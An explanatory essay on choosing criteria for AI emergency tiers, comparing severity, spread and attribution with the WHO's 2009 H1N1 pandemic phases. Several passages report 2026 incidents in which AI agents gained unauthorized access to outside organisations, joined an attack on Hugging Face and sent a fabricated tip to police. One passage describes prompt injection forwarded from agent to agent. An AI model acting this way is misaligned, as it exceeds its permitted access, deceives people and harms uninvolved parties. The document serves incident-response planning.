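# What should set the level of an AI emergency: severity, spread or strength of evidence

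## What an emergency tier does and what can move it

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system is causing serious harm, or may be about to, and routine fault handling is too slow or too weak to stop it. Governments and companies that prepare for such events usually plan in levels. Each level, or emergency tier, has a set of response measures that apply when it is declared. At a low tier, the company running the system might only watch it more closely. At a higher tier, it might cut the system's access to the internet or to customers' files, and at the top tier it might suspend the model for all users.

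Planners need a rule for moving a system from one tier to another. They could base it on how bad the harm is, how much of the system's deployment it affects, or how sure responders are that the AI, rather than a person, caused it. Planners in public health and nuclear safety faced a similar choice long before AI planners did. When the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in 2009, its pandemic phases were based on spread. Nuclear plants define each emergency class in advance by observable conditions.

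### What a tier is for

People who respond to an incident in its first hours have to act while knowing very little. Suppose an engineer on night duty sees that an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, with access to tools such as a browser or a database) has done something nobody asked for. Without tiers, she has to work out what is going on, decide how much it matters, guess whether her superiors would accept a shutdown, and then find someone with the authority to order one. Tiers narrow her task to deciding whether the event meets the condition for, say, tier two. If it does, that tier's measures take effect, because the people with authority approved them months earlier, when they had time to consider them.

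That saves time, which may be short. Participants in a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A declared tier also helps people outside the company, because a hospital, a cloud provider and a regulator that all hear "tier two" know what the others are about to do.

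The measures are fairly well understood. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the steps include watching for unexpected activity, shutting down undesired behaviour, confirming containment before the agents resume work, and notifying the government.

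There is much less agreement on when to use each measure. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when an AI escaping human oversight should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach among the companies' own safety frameworks. California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, but "reporting is not response", as the policy institute The Future Society puts it. China's national guidelines go further on paper, outlining severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*.

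Until recently, all this planning was for hypothetical events. Then, between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorized actions during training or testing, including the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga wrote that about half of these cases reached an outside party. He puts the true total above 80, but that is his own count, and his company sells security. In each case, someone had to decide how large the response should be.

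### Emergency tiers and risk tiers

Emergency tiers are easy to confuse with the risk tiers that many leading AI developers already assign to their models. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines these as categories of expected harm that specify in advance which mitigations will apply to a system. Developers mostly assign a tier by testing what the model can do, for instance how much more it helps a person make a dangerous biological agent than an ordinary internet search does. Ideally, they would also estimate the probability of each harm. In one of the paper's illustrations, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might both be unacceptable.

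A risk tier classifies a model by what it might do, while an emergency tier classifies an event that has begun. A model in the lowest risk tier can still cause an emergency by wiping a company's files, which takes no dangerous capability, and a model in a high tier can run behind good safeguards for years without causing one. The two tiers also rest on different evidence. A developer can spend weeks testing a model before release, and has no culprit to look for because nothing has happened yet. Responders to an emergency have hours to work through many logs, often with several suspects.

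Caputo and colleagues want developers to reclassify models repeatedly, from before training until after release, and they note that detecting incidents may be necessary to catch dangerous capabilities that testing missed. An emergency can therefore end with the model in a higher risk tier, but the risk tier cannot replace the emergency tier during the emergency.

### Three criteria and one hospital

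A criterion is the quantity that a tier depends on. Severity means how bad the harm is, including how hard it is to reverse. Spread means how many users, organisations, countries or instances of the system the harm affects. The third candidate, attribution confidence, means how sure responders are that an AI system caused the event by doing something it was not instructed to do.

The October practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. (The agencies write "SI control incident", for "super intelligence", because an executive order requires that term in place of "AI".) National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an agent obeys a command that an attacker hid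 in a web page, it acted on instruction, so the event is not primarily a control incident, however much damage it did.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to tidy its patient records. Staff find that the allergy and medication entries of 4,000 patients are wrong, and that there is no clean backup for 300 of them. The changes came from the agent's account, but nobody knows why. The agent may have acted unprompted, an employee may have given it a bad instruction, or an intruder may have stolen its password. The same model does the same job in 600 other hospitals, and none of them has reported trouble. The response plan has three tiers. Tier one requires closer monitoring of the model, tier two bars it from changing records in any hospital, and tier three suspends it in every hospital.

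This looks like tier three by severity, because a wrong allergy entry can kill a patient and some of the damage may be permanent. It is tier one by spread, because the trouble has reached only one of 601 hospitals. Attribution confidence puts it somewhere in between. Responders seriously suspect the agent but can't confirm or rule out that it caused the trouble, so a cautious plan would remove its permission to change records until they know more.

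Everyone in this story agrees on the facts. The three answers differ because they address three different questions, and new evidence can change one answer without changing the others. If 20 more hospitals find corrupted records by noon, spread increases sharply, but the first hospital's patients are no worse off. If investigators find a message in which an employee told the agent to overwrite those fields, attribution confidence falls sharply, but the patients are in just as much danger. Attribution still matters a good deal for choosing the remedy, because suspending the model in 600 other hospitals may stop nothing if an intruder has the password.

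### From criterion to trigger

Engineers can't observe severity directly, so they need a trigger, which is an observable condition that moves a system to a given tier. For example, the trigger might be "more than 100 patient records altered with no clean copy", used as a proxy for severity. It may be a poor proxy, because 200 records with wrong postcodes and no clean copy would meet the condition, while a single wrong insulin dose would not, even though it could do more harm.

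In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), Gomez, Ball and colleagues propose a scheme for deciding when an AI incident needs action across borders, with three outcomes: no action, an alert, or full international escalation. They define the criteria separately from the threshold values, so that countries with different tolerance for risk can use the same criteria and set different thresholds. They also warn against conditions that nobody can test under time pressure. Their example is from the EU AI Act, whose serious incidents include an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which a court could take a year or two to establish. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) has a crude but usable definition of an AI catastrophe, as an event that could be expected to kill at least dozens of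 people or do at least billions of dollars of damage.

It also contains the words "could be expected to", and the severity rating can depend heavily on them. At the hospital, no patient has yet taken a wrong drug, so severity is zero so far if it means confirmed injury, but high and rising with every ward round if it means likely injury. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many regulators borrow, distinguishes an AI incident, which leads to actual harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. The US practices make a related distinction by defining a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

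Gomez and colleagues argue that a scheme which waits for confirmed harm will fail in some of the worst cases. If someone steals the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that make up the trained system, which let the thief run a copy), the developer can see the theft but not what the thief does next. By the time anyone confirms a death or a wrecked power grid, suspending the original model won't help. Judging by the theft example alone, their argument seems right to me. But a scheme that acts on likely harm relies on forecasts, and some of those will be wrong.

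### Two errors and who pays for them

A needless escalation sets the tier higher than the event turns out to have warranted. A missed or late escalation leaves the tier too low, or raises it too late for the measures to help. Neither error implies that anyone was careless, since a decision can be sensible on the evidence available at the time and still turn out to be wrong.

A needless escalation first harms the developer, which loses revenue and reputation, and its users. If the model is shut off in 601 hospitals, clerks go back to doing the work by hand, and they make mistakes too. Caputo and colleagues say more generally that mitigations are often costly and limit what people can do with AI. The International Health Regulations, which bind countries in disease outbreaks, are similarly meant to avoid "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade". Over time, repeated false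 alarms also leave responders less time for a real emergency and may lead them to doubt the alarm when one comes.

A missed escalation mostly hurts people who had no part in the decision. According to the Mitiga co-founder, none of the outside organisations affected by the 2026 incidents was training or testing an agent at the time. They also learned of the incidents late. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and the tip went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach there.

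How much evidence responders should demand before escalating depends on how severe the harm would be. Let *p* be the probability that an event is the emergency it appears to be, *N* the loss from escalating needlessly and *M* the loss from missing a real emergency. Escalating is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *N*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *N* / (*N* + *M*). If the loss from a miss is 99 times the loss from a false alarm, any probability above 1% justifies escalating. If the two losses are equal, the probability should be above 50%. A plan that sets the required evidence or the required severity without considering the other will get some cases badly wrong.

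Suppose a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, so the public would want the developer to act at a 1% chance of an emergency. If the developer makes the decision and bears all the harm from a false alarm but only one ninety-ninth of the harm from a miss, the two errors are equally bad for it, and it will wait for even odds. Nobody knows these numbers so exactly in a real emergency, but a developer in this position would clearly tend to wait too long. Caputo and colleagues expect a similar problem with risk management in general, which companies might avoid doing properly if it undermines their ability to compete.

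### Incident, emergency and crisis

Planners often call the stages of an AI event incident, emergency and crisis. Gomez and colleagues report definitions of these terms that Nguyen wrote for The Future Society in 2025. An AI incident is limited in scope, contained without widespread spillover, and recoverable. An AI emergency is a faster-moving and more urgent threat that requires immediate national or even international intervention. An AI crisis, the most severe stage, is a disruption that causes large-scale harm, often across borders or sectors. In these terms, preparedness mainly means being able to stop hazards, incidents and emergencies from becoming crises.

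The words help describe how things get worse, but they are less useful for choosing a tier because each definition combines several criteria. "Limited in scope" is about spread, "recoverable" is about severity, and "faster-moving" is about neither. Attribution confidence is not among the criteria. The hospital's trouble is limited to one site, which fits the definition of an incident, but 300 patients' records may be gone for good, which does not. Nor is it clearly moving fast enough to be an emergency. To place it, someone would have to decide whether scope or recoverability counts for more. The WHO's phases in 2009 avoided this particular difficulty because they depended on spread alone.

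## The WHO's pandemic phases and the 2009 H1N1 declaration

The WHO introduced numbered pandemic phases in 1999 so that governments could match their preparations to the advance of a new influenza virus. It revised them in 2005 and again in April 2009, as a new H1N1 virus, soon known as swine flu, was spreading out of Mexico. The virus spread quickly but made most of those infected only mildly ill. Because the 2009 phases depended on spread alone, the WHO reached the top of its scale within seven weeks. Politicians, journalists and scientists argued for the next two years about whether it should have.

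### Six phases and no mention of severity

In its 2009 guidance, *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness and Response*, the WHO kept six phases so that countries could fit the changes into plans they already had. It rewrote the tests to make them more precise and to base them on "observable phenomena". In slightly shortened form, they are:

| Phase | Test | Main action for countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No influenza virus circulating among animals is known to have infected people | Write and rehearse national plans |
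| 2 | An animal influenza virus is known to have infected people | Same as phase 1 |
| 3 | An animal virus, or a mixture of animal and human viruses, has caused sporadic cases or small clusters, but does not pass between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community | Same as phase 1 |
| 4 | Investigators have verified that the virus passes between people well enough to sustain community-level outbreaks | Affected countries try to contain the virus at its source; the rest get ready |
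| 5 | At least two countries in the same WHO region have sustained community-level outbreaks of the virus | Affected countries carry out their pandemic plans; the rest prepare to do so very soon |
| 6 | The virus meets the phase 5 test and has also caused sustained community-level outbreaks in at least one country in another WHO region | Same as phase 5 |

The WHO divides the world into six regions, such as the Americas and the Western Pacific. Three countries are enough for phase 6 if two are in the same region and the third is in another. The phases in the table don't depend on how ill people get, so a virus that caused only a mild cold could reach phase 6 as easily as one that killed a third of the people it infected.

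The WHO warned in the guidance that the phases need not come in order, because doctors may overlook a virus with mild, unspecific symptoms until it has spread widely. The world could then go straight from phase 3 to phase 5 or 6.

Under the WHO's plan, the phase indicated where the virus was, and a separate severity rating of mild, intermediate or severe would help governments decide how disruptive their measures should be. The WHO intended to assess severity "as soon as possible" after a pandemic began. It also advised caution in tying national measures directly to a global severity rating, since countries differ in how much disease they have and how well they can cope.

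### From La Gloria to phase 6

By 6 April 2009, an influenza-like illness had affected 444 people in La Gloria, a Mexican pig-farming community of about 2,600. Around the same time, two children in southern California caught an influenza virus that local laboratories could not classify. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States confirmed that the Mexican and Californian viruses were genetically identical. *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the WHO report of a review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, reconstructs what followed.

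On 25 April an Emergency Committee of outside experts advised the WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, that the outbreak was a "public health emergency of international concern", and she declared it one the same day. It was the first event to receive this formal status under the current International Health Regulations, which came into force in 2007. The experts also advised her to leave the pandemic phase at 3 until they knew more about the virus. The WHO was thus using two alert systems at once. The emergency status lets the Director-General issue recommendations to governments, and she can declare it without waiting for outbreaks in a set number of countries.

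Two days later, with new cases confirmed in Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom, Chan raised the phase to 4. The main measure for phase 4 was rapid containment, which meant distributing antiviral drugs widely in the first affected area and quarantining people there. But the experts who recommended phase 4 concluded at the same meeting that the virus had already spread too far to contain, so the WHO told countries to focus on limiting the damage. Planners had estimated that containment would be possible for three weeks at most, and that time had passed before the WHO declared phase 4.

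On 29 April, with 148 confirmed cases in nine countries, Chan moved to phase 5. The virus was spreading between people in two countries of one region, which met the geographic test. She had reached this view with the chair, vice-chair and rapporteur of the Emergency Committee, without a discussion by the full committee.

The last step, to phase 6, took six weeks. By 18 May, Japan had reported 129 confirmed cases, Spain 103 and the United Kingdom 102, all outside the Americas. Those counts did not establish whether phase 6 had been reached, because it required sustained community outbreaks, and countries could often trace their first infections to a returning traveller. Doshi describes another reason for hesitation in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza*, published in the WHO's *Bulletin* in 2011. WHO officials worried that declaring phase 6 could cause needless panic, and they briefly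 considered adding a severity index to the phases before deciding that it would be too complex. Although the test was based on geographic spread, officials still had to judge what counted as a sustained outbreak, and some were thinking about severity when they did so.

On 11 June the Emergency Committee unanimously advised raising the phase to 6, and Chan declared a pandemic. By then 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 confirmed cases and 144 deaths. Chan called the pandemic "moderate" and said that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully, often without treatment. She ended the emergency and the pandemic phase on 10 August 2010. Laboratories had by then confirmed about 18,500 deaths, according to the WHO's review committee. The true toll may have been far higher, since many people died without being tested.

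### What a phase set off

The declaration of phase 5 prompted the WHO to immediately begin sending three million courses of the antiviral drug oseltamivir to Mexico and 71 low-income countries. It also meant that affected countries were supposed to start carrying out their national pandemic plans. The WHO's review committee found that 74% of countries had such plans.

Governments had written those plans over a decade in which they feared a pandemic of H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infects people but kills about 60% of those with confirmed infections. Planners could assume mass deaths and consider only how far the virus had spread. So although the phases measured spread alone, many of the measures countries had tied to them assumed a very severe disease. When the milder H1N1 virus met the geographic test in 2009, governments had to carry out plans made for a much worse virus or depart from them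 in the middle of an emergency.

Phase 6 also had financial consequences. The review committee confirmed that some vaccine manufacturers had advance-purchase agreements that would take effect when the WHO declared phase 6. Under such agreements, governments arrange before a pandemic to buy vaccine if one occurs. The WHO had tried to keep its vaccine decisions separate from the phases. In its 2009 guidance, it said that it would start deciding whether to recommend a switch from seasonal to pandemic vaccine independently of any formal phase change, because making a vaccine takes so long. It followed that approach, and by late May had defined the virus characteristics on which manufacturers would base the vaccine.

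But the WHO could not stop other people from attaching consequences to its scale. Lawyers can easily make a public tier a condition in a contract, because it is a single number that an outside body announces on a definite date. Once they do, the people who declare the tier also decide who gets paid. When the pandemic turned out milder than feared, critics could therefore easily allege a financial motive for the declaration.

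The first vaccines arrived about five months after governments ordered them. By the time vaccine was plentiful, people in some countries had lost interest, and trials had shown that one dose was usually enough, although planners had expected to need two. Some governments were left with unused stock, while many people elsewhere had little or no access to vaccine throughout the pandemic.

Governments also took measures that no phase called for. The WHO consistently advised against closing borders or restricting trade, but some countries cancelled flights to Mexico. Several banned pork from Mexico, the United States and Canada, although pork did not spread the virus, and one country ordered the slaughter of all its pigs. The WHO's review committee concluded that Mexico had suffered severe economic sanctions, especially early in the emergency. Mexico had reported its outbreak promptly, and seeing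 it penalized might make other governments slower to report theirs.

The scale also had more phases than distinct sets of actions. Phases 1 to 3 called for the same preparations, and a country with outbreaks had the same instructions in phase 6 as in phase 5. The declaration of 11 June therefore changed almost none of the official actions for Mexico. It did affect vaccine contracts and countries that the virus had not yet reached, and it made headlines worldwide.

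The public could easily assume that a higher phase meant greater danger. Doshi compares the phases with the Saffir–Simpson hurricane scale, on which a category 5 storm is more violent than a category 2. WHO officials tried hard to prevent this misunderstanding. Two days before the declaration, Keiji Fukuda, who led the WHO's work on health security, told journalists that phase 6 would not mean "that the severity of the situation has increased". Shin Young-soo, the WHO's director for the Western Pacific, said the same in a statement published in Scoop's *"The world should stay on its toes," says WHO* (2009). Chan later told the review committee that the WHO had meant the phases to raise alertness gradually without alarming people, but that "in reality, it had the opposite effect".

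### The dispute over the definition

For more than six years, the WHO's web page on pandemic preparedness began by describing an influenza pandemic as causing several epidemics at once around the world, "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, five days after the move to phase 5, the WHO removed those words without noting the change on the page. The new text stated only that a pandemic may occur when a virus appears to which people have no immunity.

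According to Doshi, the WHO changed the wording in response to a question from a CNN reporter. The WHO's review committee attributed the change to a routine check of influenza pages, in which the web manager noticed that the old wording actually described an H5N1 pandemic. Both accounts may be true, since the reporter's question could have prompted the check.

The edit became important in 2010, when politicians began to investigate the pandemic response. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, and its parliamentary assembly (PACE) consists of members of national parliaments. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, written for PACE's health committee, Flynn (2010) said that the conduct of the WHO and of European and national health authorities gave "rise to alarm" and had distorted public health priorities. According to Doshi, the Council charged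 that the WHO could declare a pandemic only because it had first changed the definition to remove the need to show that the disease was severe.

The full assembly endorsed its committee's conclusions on 24 June 2010. The vote was 60 to one with one abstention, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO flu misconduct debate polarising as independent review advances* (2010). In a statement that day, PACE (2010) cited "overwhelming evidence" that the WHO had vastly overrated the seriousness of the pandemic, and complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear.

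The WHO denied that it had changed any definition. It said in a press release that the phrase about enormous numbers of deaths had never been part of the formal definition, that it had never sent the phrase to member states, and that the phrase had been on its website "for some months". A WHO communications officer was more conciliatory, saying of the page, "It's not a definition, but we recognize that it could be taken as such."

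Doshi argues that each side was partly right. The WHO could not have changed its definition of pandemic influenza, because it had never formally adopted one. It had published descriptions of what a pandemic would be like and, separately, tests for each phase. Chan declared the pandemic because the virus met the phase 6 test, which the edit to the web page did not change. The critics had mistaken a description for a definition, but the mistake was natural because the sentence was worded like a definition and had been displayed prominently for six years. It also matched what the WHO had written elsewhere, including its statement in a 2005 document that "large numbers of deaths will occur" in a pandemic.

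Doshi also disputes the WHO's defence that its criteria were clear and "hard to bend", because the criteria had changed between editions of its guidance. The 2005 edition required a new subtype of influenza, meaning a new combination of the two surface proteins that give a virus its H and N numbers. H1N1 viruses had circulated among people for decades, so on this reading the 2009 virus would not have qualified. The 2009 edition required only a new "reassortant", a virus assembled from pieces of existing ones, which the 2009 virus clearly was. The WHO posted this edition on 25 April, the day Chan declared the emergency.

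The drafting history largely explains that coincidence, however bad it looks. The WHO began the revision in November 2007, held several consultations, and posted a draft online for comment in October and November 2008, months before anyone had heard of the new virus. It received more than 600 comments.

The WHO's guidance had addressed severity since at least 1999, though neither side emphasized this history. That year, the WHO wrote that it would declare a pandemic once a new subtype had caused several outbreaks in one country and spread to others, with disease patterns showing that "serious morbidity and mortality is likely in at least one segment of the population". By 2005, severity was only one of several factors officials might consider when choosing between phases 3, 4 and 5. In 2009, the WHO separated it from the phases altogether. The review committee maintained that none of the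 three documents had made severity a required element of a pandemic. That is hard to reconcile with the 1999 wording, which reads like a condition for declaring a pandemic.

As critics said, the WHO had once tied the declaration to serious disease and later stopped doing so. But the change took place over ten years and mostly in public, not in a web edit of May 2009 as they claimed. It is far from clear that the old rule would have changed the outcome, because H1N1 was unusually dangerous for pregnant women and put many previously healthy young people in intensive care, which might well have counted as serious illness in "one segment of the population".

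### What the Fineberg committee found

The WHO's Executive Board welcomed Chan's proposal for a review in January 2010, and the committee under Fineberg published its final report in 2011. The WHO had appointed the members, which is a reason for some caution about their verdict. But they had unrestricted access to internal documents and heard evidence in public, including from leading critics such as Flynn and the editor of the *British Medical Journal*, which had published an editorial about conflicts of interest.

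The WHO's review committee found no evidence of malfeasance, and no attempts by commercial interests to influence the WHO's decisions or the advice it received. As far as its members could determine, no critic had produced direct evidence of such influence either. The timing also counts against the charge that Chan rushed to phase 6 to enrich vaccine makers. The committee concluded that she had waited until sustained community spread in several regions was undeniable, and someone eager to activate the contracts would have had little reason to wait.

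The committee answered the charge of exaggeration by insisting that critics judge the WHO by what it could have known at the time. A study of 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico between late March and 1 June 2009 found that 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died. In August 2009, scientific advisers to the US president still described 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths as a possible scenario. The middle and top of that range proved far too high. Severity remained very uncertain through the middle of the year, well after governments had needed to order vaccine.

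The committee was much more critical of how the WHO had handled severity and explained itself. It found no "consistent, measurable and understandable" account of how severe the pandemic was. WHO officials used words such as "mild" and "moderate" without defining them, sometimes for one patient's illness and sometimes for the whole pandemic. Chan used "moderate" on 11 June, although it was not on the three-point scale in the guidance. The committee also called the phase structure needlessly complex, and judged that phases leading up to a pandemic were more useful for planning than for managing an emergency.

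Many of its other criticisms concerned secrecy. The WHO kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members confidential until August 2010, to protect them from outside pressure. Five members and one adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, and the WHO had judged none serious enough to exclude anyone. That judgement may have been correct, but outsiders could not check it while the emergency lasted, and some assumed the conflicts were serious. The review committee also faulted Chan for consulting only part of the Emergency Committee before phase 5, and the WHO for the unannounced web edit and for ending its routine press conferences after declaring phase 6. Accusations about the drug industry began in July 2009, but the WHO did not answer them until 3 December.

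The committee proposed fewer phases, perhaps only a baseline, an alert and a pandemic. It also asked the WHO to develop measures of severity and practise using them on every influenza epidemic, so that they would be ready for the next pandemic. It thought the definition of a pandemic could still depend on spread and should leave out severity, which should guide what governments did once a pandemic had started. This was close to the design of the 2009 guidance, but with a working severity assessment.

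### The case for a spread criterion

In the spring of 2009, the WHO could not have reliably based its phases on severity. On 24 April, Mexico had nearly 1,000 mostly unconfirmed cases and 59 deaths, suggesting that the disease killed about 6% of the people who caught it. By 18 May, Mexico had reported 68 deaths among 3,103 confirmed cases, or about 2%, while the United States had reported five among 5,123, or about 0.1%. These ratios are poor estimates of how deadly the virus was, because they depend heavily on whom doctors tested. But they were the kind of figure available to a Director-General who had to choose a phase, and the May ratios differed by a factor of about 20 between the two neighbouring countries.

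Hospital figures were also hard to use. Mexico and some other countries at first admitted every patient to hospital to control the spread, and some national protocols required doctors to admit every pregnant woman who had the virus. Both practices raised the recorded hospitalisation rate even though patients were no sicker. Countries with few beds reported low rates because they could admit fewer patients. The WHO's review committee accepted that severity is especially hard to estimate early in an outbreak and that it varies by place and over time. A single global tier based on severity might have risen sharply in April on the Mexican figures and fallen in May on the American ones, and national plans might have started and stopped with it.

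Spread was much easier to establish. Laboratories could identify the virus, and officials could find out whether it was passing between people who had not travelled. The phase 6 test also did not depend on accurate counts, because officials only needed to know whether a country had an outbreak. They could still tell that if the country missed nine out of ten infections. But the surveillance that made this possible had taken decades to build. The WHO had run an influenza surveillance network since 1952, and by the time of the pandemic it included 136 national centres in 106 countries, with gaps, especially in Africa. Without such a network, spread would be little easier to establish than severity.

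Spread also gives warning, which matters when a remedy takes a long time to produce. A government that waited for reliable severity figures before ordering a vaccine would have received it too late for a severe pandemic. Many member states told the review committee that they would rather do too much than too little about an uncertain threat that might be serious.

Doshi finds that attitude too expensive if it means treating every new influenza virus as a potential worst case. He argues that the word "pandemic" must imply some severity, because governments wrote separate pandemic plans on the assumption that a pandemic needs a different response from seasonal influenza. If a pandemic can be as mild as a normal winter, the separate plans have no clear purpose. He would rather have responses vary with the threat than switch between "seasonal" and "pandemic". He adds that if a widespread and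 severe disease appears, few people will need convincing to act. That point is weaker than the rest, since by the time the severity is obvious to everyone, it may be too late to make a vaccine.

Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify which decision the tier is meant to govern. A government can judge from a virus's spread how likely it is to face the virus, and that is enough to justify cheap or slow preparations such as testing, stockpiling and starting work on a vaccine. The benefit of closing schools or vaccinating a whole population depends on how much harm the virus would otherwise do. By June 2009 nearly every country could expect H1N1 to arrive, so a further rise in the phase gave governments little help in deciding whether to take these more expensive measures. The WHO had chosen a sensible criterion for issuing an alert, but many governments had tied it to measures that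 needed a severity criterion as well.

### What replaced the phases

In 2013 the WHO cut the six phases to four. The interpandemic phase is the period between influenza pandemics. The alert phase begins when someone identifies a new influenza subtype in humans, the pandemic phase is the period of global spread, and the transition phase follows as the global risk falls. The WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness* states that these phases "are not linked to actions to be taken at the national or subnational level". Each country is supposed to assess the risk for itself and scale its response to the actual severity, so responses may come at different times in different places if the virus spreads unevenly.

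After this change, the global phases were no longer emergency tiers in the sense used here, because no set of measures takes effect when the WHO declares one. They describe the global situation, and governments decide how to respond. This removes the main fault of 2009, when a declaration based on geographic spread could trigger plans written for a catastrophe. But the phases also lose much of a tier's usefulness, because a health minister who hears that the pandemic phase has begun still has to work out what to do. A country with little capacity to assess risk gets less help from the global scale than it did before.

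In 2024 the WHO's member states added a new top level, the "pandemic emergency", to the International Health Regulations. It has been in force since September 2025. The Director-General can declare one only for a communicable disease that already amounts to a public health emergency of international concern, and only if it also meets four tests. The disease must have, or be at high risk of having, "wide geographical spread to and within multiple States". It must exceed, or be at high risk of exceeding, the capacity of health systems to respond in those states. It must cause, or be at high risk of causing, "substantial social and/or economic disruption". It must also require "rapid, equitable and enhanced coordinated international action".

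Spread is still the first test, but it is no longer sufficient. The tests about health systems and disruption account for severity through its effects, so the Director-General does not have to estimate a fatality rate before anyone can measure one. They also depend on more than the virus, because the same disease could overwhelm hospitals in a poor country but not in a rich one.

H1N1 would have been a difficult case under these rules. On 11 June 2009 it clearly met the test of geographical spread. But hospitals in most countries were coping, one of the WHO's reasons for calling the pandemic moderate, so the virus had not exceeded the capacity of health systems. Chan would have had to decide whether it was at "high risk" of doing so, weighing the alarming hospital figures from Mexico against thousands of mild American cases.

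## Spread: how much of an AI deployment is affected

The WHO could base its phases on spread because laboratories could establish who had the virus. With an AI system, "how many are affected" can refer to three numbers, which may differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Exposure is the number of instances that carry a fault, where an instance is one running copy or session of the model. Misbehaviour is the number of instances in which the fault shows. The harm count is the number of people, systems or countries harmed as a result.

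### Three numbers from one fault

Suppose a company runs a million sessions of an AI agent every day, all on the same weights, and a fault sometimes makes the agent delete files it should leave alone. All million sessions are exposed to the fault, but the agent misbehaves in only 1 in 10,000, or 100 sessions a day. Only two of those cause harm, because the other users have backups. Now suppose the company's response plan suspends the model once a fault "affects more than 1% of the deployment". If "affects" means exposure, the figure is 100% and the company suspends the model immediately. If it means misbehaviour, the figure is 0.01%, and if it means harm, 0.0002%, so the model stays on.

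The hospital example has the same ambiguity. One of 601 sites was affected, which pointed to tier one. But if the fault lies in the model, all 601 hospitals have it, and that level of exposure points to tier three.

The counts also depend on how much people use the system. If a smaller company ran 1,000 sessions a day on the same weights, its agent would misbehave about once every ten days and do harm about once every 500 days. Its engineers might well dismiss the first case as a fluke, although each session there is exactly as risky as one at the larger company.

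In the invented example, misbehaving sessions far outnumber harmful ones, but the harms can also outnumber the misbehaving sessions. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, which test what its models can do. It found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organisations, involving six runs, or about one in 23,500, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). Those six runs breached three organisations, and a software package from one of them ran on 15 systems belonging to people with no connection to the test. In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, about 700 of more than 1,000 agents took part, and they had one main victim, according to a New York Times analysis relayed by the Greek news site enikos.gr in *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αρχίζει να ξεφεύγει από τον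 ανθρώπινο έλεγχο*.

The earliest of Anthropic's six runs dated from April, so the known count was zero for about three months while the actual count rose. Any figure for misbehaviour is a minimum until someone looks through the logs.

Responders also cannot safely apply a rate measured in one setting to another. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested agents on a cybersecurity task and found unauthorized real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns that this is not a failure rate for commercial products, because the testers deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. Applying it to a million ordinary sessions a day would predict 82,000 misbehaving agents daily.

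### Why a model is not like a virus

A fault in a model's weights is present from the day of release in every session that runs those weights, whatever the country. In an epidemic, by contrast, exposure starts small and grows, so a country far from the first outbreak has some time to prepare. If reports of a model fault rise week after week, the reason may simply be that more people are using the model. A country with no reports may only have had fewer chances to see the fault.

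A remedy can reach every user as quickly as a fault can. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an update to ChatGPT's default model reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards in difficult mental-health conversations by 65% in recent live use. The H1N1 vaccine took months to arrive. Developers lose this advantage in speed if they have published the model's weights, because copies on other people's computers keep the fault.

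Some faults, however, lie outside the weights. Anthropic's three incidents happened because a test environment had live internet access by mistake, while the model's instructions described a simulation with no internet. Only the runs in that environment were exposed, not every copy of Claude. Responders often can't tell in the first hour whether a fault lies in the weights or outside them, so their estimate of exposure may range from a few dozen sessions to all of them.

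The comparison with an epidemic fits much better when agents pass a problem to one another. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, explained in a public comment that language models do not clearly separate instructions from data, so a malicious instruction in an email or a document can redirect the agent that reads it. If the instruction also tells the agent to forward the email, the next agent may do the same. If each agent passed it to two others within an hour, the tenth hour alone would bring more than 1,000 new cases. Agents can also spread code, as happened with the package on those 15 systems.

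Spread from a shared fault and spread from one agent to another need different triggers. Suppose a plan raises the tier at 500 misbehaving instances. A fault in the weights might produce 500 cases a day for months without getting worse. An instruction that agents forward to each other might cause more than 500 new cases in the ninth hour and twice as many in the tenth. For the forwarded instruction, evidence that it can pass from one system to the next should count for more than the number of cases so far, as evidence of human-to-human transmission did in the WHO's test for pandemic phase 4.

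### The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels

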